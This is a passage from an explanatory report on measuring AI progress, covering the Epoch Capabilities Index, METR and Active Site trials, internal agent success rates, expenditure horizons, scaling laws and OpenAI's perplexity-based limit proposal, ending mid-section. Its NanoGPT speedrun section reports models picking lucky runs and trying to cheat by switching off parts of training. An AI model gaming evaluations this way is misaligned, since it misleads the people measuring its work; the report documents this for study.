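Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither the ECI nor any other measure of AI capability has this property.

On an interval scale, equal differences always represent equal amounts. Temperature in Celsius is an example, because a rise of ten degrees is the same amount of warming wherever it starts. Claims about the speed of progress require an interval scale. Suppose the best model's ECI is 140, 150 and 160 in three successive years. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the horizons might be 1, 4 and 16 hours. Progress is steady in points, but the second gain in hours is four times the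 first, even though both scales put the same models in the same order.

Lewis shows that measuring capability in hours, though it may seem more natural, leads to a strange conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. If capability were proportional to horizon length, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suspects that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady progress would make horizons grow exponentially.

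The ECI avoids that result, but its spacing comes from the logistic curve. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. The scores alone are not evidence that the second improvement is twice as large. Using a different curve for all benchmarks would change little, as Lewis accepts. Ho and colleagues tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve.

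The more serious assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, once shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share a shape. If each benchmark can have its own, the data show only how the models rank. Benchmark builders also design new tests to distinguish between current models, so a change in the tests could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

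Better tests would solve only part of this. If every question had the same slope, an extra point would always multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The scale would then be a true interval scale for answering test questions, but maths ability could still rise faster or slower than the ability to answer maths questions.

People's impressions don't support equal steps either. Ho and colleagues estimate that models may have improved twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users were less impressed by the later jump. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump less noticeable, and that their data on early models are sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of the jumps come largely from the method.

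One commenter replied that practically everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. The better defence of the index is that many of its uses don't need equal steps. It can rank models and predict their results on other measures. In Ho and colleagues' data, it correlated with the logarithm of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind depends mainly on when American models reached the same level, and stretching the scale would hardly change that date.

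A statement like "AI is improving twice as fast" is meaningful only with a specified scale. For example, Epoch AI's finding that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 is about ECI points. Smoothly rescaling the scores could not create or remove a truly sudden break in the trend, but joining older tests to newer ones could.

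## Checking test results against real work

Benchmark tasks are a narrow sample of the work staff do, so even a perfect scale of test scores would leave an employer unsure how well an AI system could do that work. For example, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most tests of AI research cover software engineering and leave out steps such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They want companies to track the real work as well, through randomised trials, staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. These methods have different faults, so they can partly correct each other.

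### Trials with programmers

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, so easy and hard tasks were about equally likely to be in either group. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

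The slowdown was measured with models that are now long out of date. The developers also knew their code very well, which probably left AI less to add. But their mistaken impression still matters, because so much of the evidence about AI at work is self-reported. METR (2026) cites two self-reported estimates of the productivity gain, about fourfold from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and about twofold from METR's own work, and says both organizations urge a great deal of caution.

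METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thought a real speedup was likely but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*.

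The trial ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some declined to take part, and others kept back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and does nothing for the other five. The true time saving is 25%, but if the developer keeps back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures only 14%.

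Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Someone who works on three one-hour tasks in parallel and finishes them all after 90 minutes has taken 50% longer on each task but completed the work in half the time. METR is now exploring other methods, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. These transcripts are plentiful, but they don't show how long the same person would have taken without the agent.

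### Novices in a laboratory

Models already beat experts on some written science tests, which raises the worry that they could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. A 2026 trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 novices doing real lab work. The tasks together resembled building a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

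The main outcome was completing the core of that process. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better.

Pooling the individual tasks gives more data, and this analysis put success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the internet group's rate, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models made novices generally capable in the lab, but it can't rule out that they doubled the success rate on a task. It also can't show how much a trained biologist would gain. No similar lab trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. Trials generally lag behind the models because they take months to run and analyse.

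### More code, but not many more releases

It is much easier to count a firm's output before and after its staff get AI tools. In one firm, pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code, reached 2.09 times their baseline. This count covers ordinary work at full scale, and nobody has to give up their tools. But without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as new hires or a looming deadline. The count also rises if programmers start splitting the same work into smaller requests.

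Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Much of the difference could come from the work around the code. If writing code takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part a times faster, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-s)+s/a}$$

An increase of 180% means a is 2.8. If writing code originally took 36% of the time, the overall speedup is 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even if the code then appeared instantly, releases would rise by only 56%. The 36% is a made-up figure chosen to fit, and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding. Still, the calculation shows that a large gain in one step is compatible with a small gain in releases.

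Review is one of the steps that remain. METR found in March 2026 that many repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the actual projects. Researchers at OpenAI have similar complaints, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Some of the extra code may also not be worth releasing, and users don't have more time to try new software just because there is more of it. These limits don't make 30% a ceiling, because firms can reorganise and AI may get better at reviewing too.

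### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can also check whether agents complete the tasks their staff give them. OpenAI published its first such figures in September 2026. It uses an AI classifier to judge from the sessions whether the agent did what the researcher asked, then groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would have taken a person.

So neither the success nor the human time is a direct measurement. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can noticeably skew the success rate. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Tasks could also count as successes if a person had helped. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

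In the November update, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Those differences make the rise harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose agents do only two kinds of work, succeeding on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without the agents improving. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may explain part of its gain, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The bias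 could easily go the other way, though, because people who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

Giving old and new models the same sample of past requests would fix this, or companies could at least hold the mix of tasks constant when comparing months. Outsiders can't do either because they don't have the logs. They depend on what companies choose to publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November study of its research.

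Google DeepMind has published a similar chart, but for one period only, so it shows no trend.

### Are real horizons 30 times shorter?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that the famous charts badly mislead people about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends imply the same success rate on tasks of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

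A gap certainly exists, but its size is much less certain because the benchmark side of Naam's comparison is an extrapolation. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, using the rule that five points double the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than that, not 33 times. The extrapolation is reasonable, since newer models are better, but it accounts for about half of the ratio.

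The two sides may also be timing different people. METR times skilled contractors who are new to the project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, that alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam replies that the gaps are bigger than tenfold, which is true, but the unexplained part would then be far smaller than his headline figure.

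The choice of 80% matters even more. METR's logistic curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, placing the tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of each range:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

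Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, in the table the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the implied 80% horizon barely changed. This may explain how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam, looking at the 80% horizon from June to October, sees growth far below the benchmark trend.

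A plausible reason is that researchers sometimes ask for something unclear or impossible, and sometimes the agent's tools break. If such problems ruin one request in ten, regardless of length, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that cuts the horizon to just over a third. If they ruin two in ten, only a perfect agent could reach 80%, and the horizon would stay near zero however much the models improved. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for these problems and says that his conclusions hardly change. His adjustment makes sense for judging ability, but a manager may prefer the raw figure because real requests are often ambiguous.

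Changes in delegation also weaken his claim about slow growth, for the same reason they weaken OpenAI's claim about fast growth. If researchers gave their agents tasks in October that were as long as June's but harder, the horizon would have grown more than the records show.

METR's own results support Naam on one important point. METR notes that on two earlier benchmarks of AI research, agents did better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. The larger and costlier a project is, the less we should expect good results on short tasks to carry over to it. On METR's November tasks, described by Kinniment and colleagues, agents showed a related weakness in work that calls for judgement.

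AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. The papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They also stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, an extrapolated horizon of several days might lead people to expect agents to handle this kind of long, open-ended project.

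Agents can still be useful when their 80% horizon is short. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task and checking its work takes 20 minutes, delegating saves the researcher about an hour on average. If checking takes 90 minutes, delegating loses seven minutes on average. How much agents help therefore depends on how long checking takes as well as on the success rate. OpenAI's researchers seem to find delegating worthwhile. In October, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. Asked hypothetically what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

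### At what budget people become the better buy

Success rates and time horizons leave out what the agent costs. An agent that matches a programmer isn't much of a bargain if it needs $10,000 of computing to do so. METR's expenditure horizon puts both on the same scale. It is the budget B* at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement:

$$G_{\text{agent}}(B^*) = G_{\text{human}}(B^*)$$

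G is the gain from spending a given amount, which ideally includes wages, model use and computing for experiments. For the same spending, the agent produces a larger gain than the person below B* and a smaller one above it. Measuring gains gives more information per run than recording a pass or a fail, but it requires a task with a clear numerical goal and fairly steady progress, and much of AI research has neither.

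METR explains the crossing with an apple-picking model. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, so running it again gains little, while people can reach higher ones. Under this model, an agent will also look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (for background, see The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Two prolific contributors told METR how long their improvements had taken, which implied about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup. Estimates by a language model roughly agreed. At $150 an hour, each 1% speedup would cost around $2,500.

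The agents started from record 78, with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and METR spent more than $10,000 on them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions, because they had picked out lucky runs. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, or roughly one second each. Across all models, expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The Decoder puts the total human effort on the contest at around $250,000, so the agents contributed very little by comparison.

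Even the real gains came mostly from modest ideas. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the better models' changes could go into the project, but described most of them as parameter tweaking, though he liked one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% gain costs people $5,000 rather than $2,500, an agent that gets stuck at 1% has an expenditure horizon of $5,000 instead of $2,500 for the same result. The $2,500 also covers only labour, while experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Including the cost of people's experiments would make the agents look better. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on this contest, and such training could have inflated the agents' results.

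The horizon also differs from the amount saved. If an agent gains 1% from its first $500 of spending and nothing after that, its horizon is $2,500, but a sensible buyer would stop at $500 and save $2,000.

The experiment's biggest limitation is that the agents worked alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. A person with an agent could do better than either alone, or worse than a person alone, as in METR's 2025 trial. Settling this would require another randomised trial, which would face the same difficulties as METR's.

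Newer models may also do much better alone. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a company page, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest where lower scores are better. Claude Fable 5 scored 3,010 within 24 hours, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8's best result in a three-day run, and eventually reached 2,726. These results can't be converted into expenditure horizons without data on human costs, but they suggest that METR's $3,300 figure is already out of date.

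## How compute and data predict a model's performance

Every test described so far needs a finished model, and by then the developer has already paid for the training. Scaling laws let a developer estimate a large model's loss before training it, using results from a series of smaller models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It is much harder to predict which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do.

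### Where the factor of six comes from

The rule of thumb for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Almost every parameter is a weight. When the network processes a token, it multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter.

During training, the program also works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error. For every layer, it makes two more calculations of the same size. One finds how the layer's weights should change, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. Each takes two operations per parameter, which brings the total to six.

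The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes significant when models train on very long texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters that each token uses. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token takes about as much compute to train as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model on the same text.

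### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable, and two good writers would continue the same sentence differently. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and data grow.

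The formula gets its name from Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind built to test its results. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.4\times10^{12}) \approx 5.9\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For the loss, the best constants come from a later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI: E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They give

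$$L \approx 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 \approx 1.97$$

About 92% of this loss is the floor, which no amount of compute can remove.

With a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. Making the model 1% larger lowers the second term by about α percent, and the matching 1% cut in data raises the third by about β percent. Loss is lowest when the two changes cancel out:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

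Combining this with C = 6ND gives the best model size and amount of data:

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}},\quad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the 2024 constants, the two exponents on compute are 0.51 and 0.49, so model size and data should grow at almost the same rate. For Chinchilla's budget, the formula recommends 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose. These three models would all cost 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train:

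| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.992 |

A well-balanced model could match either of the other two with about half the compute, even though the differences look small. Developers still often choose one closer to the first row, because the smaller model costs a quarter as much to run per token it produces.

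### The revisions of 2022 and 2024

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling law in 2020. The law implied that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. GPT-3 followed this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should instead each grow by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. Chinchilla then beat DeepMind's older Gopher on most tasks, although Gopher was four times larger and had used about as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 result to training schedules that didn't match the length of the runs. Porian and colleagues (2024) found that other details mattered more, including how the 2020 study counted the compute in the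 network's last layer.

The 2024 refit corrected an error in the 2022 paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways, and the constants in their formula gave a different answer from the other two methods. For Chinchilla's budget, those constants imply a model of only 30 to 40 billion parameters, depending on how the exponents are rounded. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a chart in the paper and found that the formula fitted it badly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their refit agrees with the other two methods.

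The refit also raised the estimated loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82. That increase is larger than either of the terms that more compute can reduce in the Chinchilla example, so estimates of how far loss can still fall are much less certain than estimates of the best split between model size and data. All these constants are also specific to DeepMind's training text and its way of cutting text into tokens, so other developers have to fit their own.

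### From loss to success on tasks

Loss is averaged over every token, including commas and the second halves of common words, but success on a task may depend on a few tokens that are rare in the test text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) argues against reporting one loss for text that mixes many domains, and measures how well models fit each of 546 domains.

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because a model may give the right answer a higher probability than its predecessor did and still choose a wrong option whose probability has also risen.

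The usual approach is to predict in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to success. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) fits the second step in six small experiments:

$$z = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma y}$$

Here z is the average error rate on six benchmarks, y is the loss in bits per byte of text (instead of per token), and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. For an ordinary model that reads tokens, the constants (ε = 0.75, k = 934 and γ = 8.78) imply an error rate of 69% at a loss of 1.1, 61% at 1.0 and 40% at 0.9. So each equal drop in loss reduces the error rate by more than the previous one.

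All six experiments followed a smooth curve, but the curve can't continue indefinitely, because at 0.8 bits per byte it would give an error rate below zero. The curve depends on the kind of model. For a model that reads raw bytes, 1.0 bits per byte corresponds to an error rate of 66% instead of 61%.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plots public models' average benchmark scores against their loss per character on outside text and finds something close to a straight line. This needn't conflict with the bending curve, because any smooth curve looks fairly straight over a short range. Averaging over many benchmarks also hides the ones that don't follow the line.

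Performance on many individual benchmarks does not scale reliably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks did. It also cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to ability even when model size, network design or tokenizer changes, provided the training data stays the same. Loss is therefore a good guide for a developer that varies only model size on its own data. It is a weaker guide for comparing models from two companies, which have different data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to models with nearly identical losses and substantially different results on tasks.

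### Abilities that appear suddenly

On some tasks, small models score close to zero and larger ones suddenly do well. Wei and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent. If they are common, developers can't use small training runs to predict what a large one will be able to do.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps often come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p:

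$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^{10}$$

If p rises steadily from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score goes from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The model improves gradually, but the test seems to show a sudden new ability. Counting correct tokens instead would have shown the improvement much earlier.

This is a good explanation for many of the jumps, and forecasters can act on it by measuring partial success. The jumps still matter to users, because a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, better metrics reduce the irregularity but don't remove it.

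Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and the scoring rule can't easily explain why. In one such task, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" but ends in a different word from the usual "fonder". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" anyway, presumably because they had memorised the saying better. On some of these tasks, performance improves again in still larger models, so a trend fitted to small and medium models would wrongly predict further decline.

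Du and colleagues (2024) plotted ability against loss instead of model size and found that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a threshold. This makes these sudden gains easier to describe, but researchers can locate the threshold only by training a model past it.

### Laws fitted across public models

Few people can afford to train dozens of models just to fit a curve. Observational scaling laws use models that already exist. Ruan and colleagues (2024) took benchmark scores for about 100 public models and reduced them to a few underlying abilities, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index reduces them to one. In outline, they then fitted

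$$S = \theta_f \ln C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{success} = \sigma(wS + b)$$

S is an underlying ability, C is training compute, and σ is the logistic curve. Each family of models, such as Meta's Llama series, has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The weights w and b link ability to success on one task. All the families share these weights, so the fit for a family with only three or four models can also use data from the others.

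The data have a serious weakness because they come from choices companies made for their own reasons. Newer models use more compute, but many have also trained on material that resembles the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can make task performance look more predictable while making the effect of compute harder to separate from that of release date. It estimates the best score attainable with a given amount of compute instead of the average score, so badly tuned models distort the result less.

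*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a model's accuracy will change as training continues. The network was trained on the records of open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

An average error of two points is impressive if accuracy rose by 20 points over the forecast period, but much less so if it rose by three. The method also uses the model's accuracy so far, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a training run than whether to start one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that earlier methods had not been tested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, the kind of hard reasoning tasks used to compare today's leading models.

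### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, and users can use more of it by letting the finished model reason for longer. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts in which the model's accuracy on a maths exam rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of either kind of compute. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't derive a scaling law from the charts.

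Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published a fitted law for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{b}}$$

R is the success rate after reinforcement learning with compute C. It starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling, R_max. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and b sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and b is 1. It reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. The second tripling takes three times as much additional compute as the first but adds only 6 percentage points, compared with 10.

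In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. They extrapolated by a factor of two, compared with 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Some training recipes changed the ceiling on performance, while others changed only how fast the model approached it, so the recipe that looks best in a short run may do worse in a long one.

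The best-tested relationships for longer reasoning are AISI's curves of success against token budget, which differ between tasks and models. Developers therefore have no single formula for dividing a budget between pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning.

The later stages of training have produced large gains. OpenAI made both o1 and o3 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which relays reporting by The Information. If so, the 4.4 points that separate them on the ECI came after pretraining. Record-setting reasoning models gained 13 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, while Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models gain 6 points a year.

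### OpenAI's perplexity series

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5, figures that developers normally keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the industry should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He gives the figures as log-perplexity, which is the same as loss.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
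|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | an unnamed model with groundbreaking maths results |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | "further transformative capabilities", not yet seen |

OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is repetitive, so the losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97. OpenAI chose this measure because its staff rely on it most, but the company concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

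The chart in the post also covers the models in between, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that it shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2.

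The flat stretch fits with an August 2025 report in The Decoder, which said that changes to pretraining had worked on OpenAI's small models but not on larger ones, and that OpenAI had meant the model released as GPT-4.5 to be a bigger step. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

But the flat stretch is also the best argument against using perplexity alone. Reasoning models arrived during it and could do far more than GPT-4, so a limit based only on perplexity would have missed one of the period's largest advances. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically improves ability without lowering perplexity.

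Some of the flatness could come from a change of tokenizer. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the switch from cl100k, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k, which OpenAI confirms it used for GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If o200k produces 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.91 with the new tokenizer is equivalent to 0.86 with the old one. An uncorrected switch would hide progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

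The researcher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he says OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Random noise is probably not the main problem. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of about 2, even 10,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of only 0.02, and the fall from GPT-4 to the maths model was 0.15. The real error would be larger because tokens in the same file aren't independent. It would be a bigger problem if newer models had trained on a lot of code that resembles OpenAI's, since their losses would then fall faster on this sample than on other text.

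It is also unclear what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which losses. OpenAI matched abilities to losses afterwards, using a handful of models that were also improving in other ways. Pachocki doesn't name any particular ability in his forecast for losses of 0.68–0.70, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

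The unknown floor makes the next step even harder to interpret. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 9% of the loss above the floor if the floor is zero, 27% if it is 0.5 and 44% if it is 0.6. If that loss shrinks with compute at the rate found in the Chinchilla refit, the step would take about 1.7, 6 or 25 times as much compute, respectively. That rate may not carry over to OpenAI's code, but the example shows that a perplexity figure is little help in predicting how hard the next improvement will be.

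Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no initial limit or date. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. One advantage over a limit on training compute is that this limit would also count progress from better algorithms, which lower perplexity too.

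Microsoft has already shown that two companies' models can be compared. It ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test code, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This was easy because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. For other developers, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

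At four bytes per token, a loss of 0.819 would be about 0.30 bits per byte. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes the tokenizer problem but not the difference in training data. A developer that trained on less code would get a worse score on OpenAI's sample, and could stay under a limit with a model that was just as capable in other areas. Testing on many kinds of text, as Magnusson and colleagues did, would make that harder, provided the developers had not trained on any of it.

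## Estimating the compute and money a capability takes

A model's loss doesn't show what the model cost to build. Few developers of closed models publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the companies and the press reveal.

### Two ways to count

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods. One counts operations, which for language models means the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

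$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

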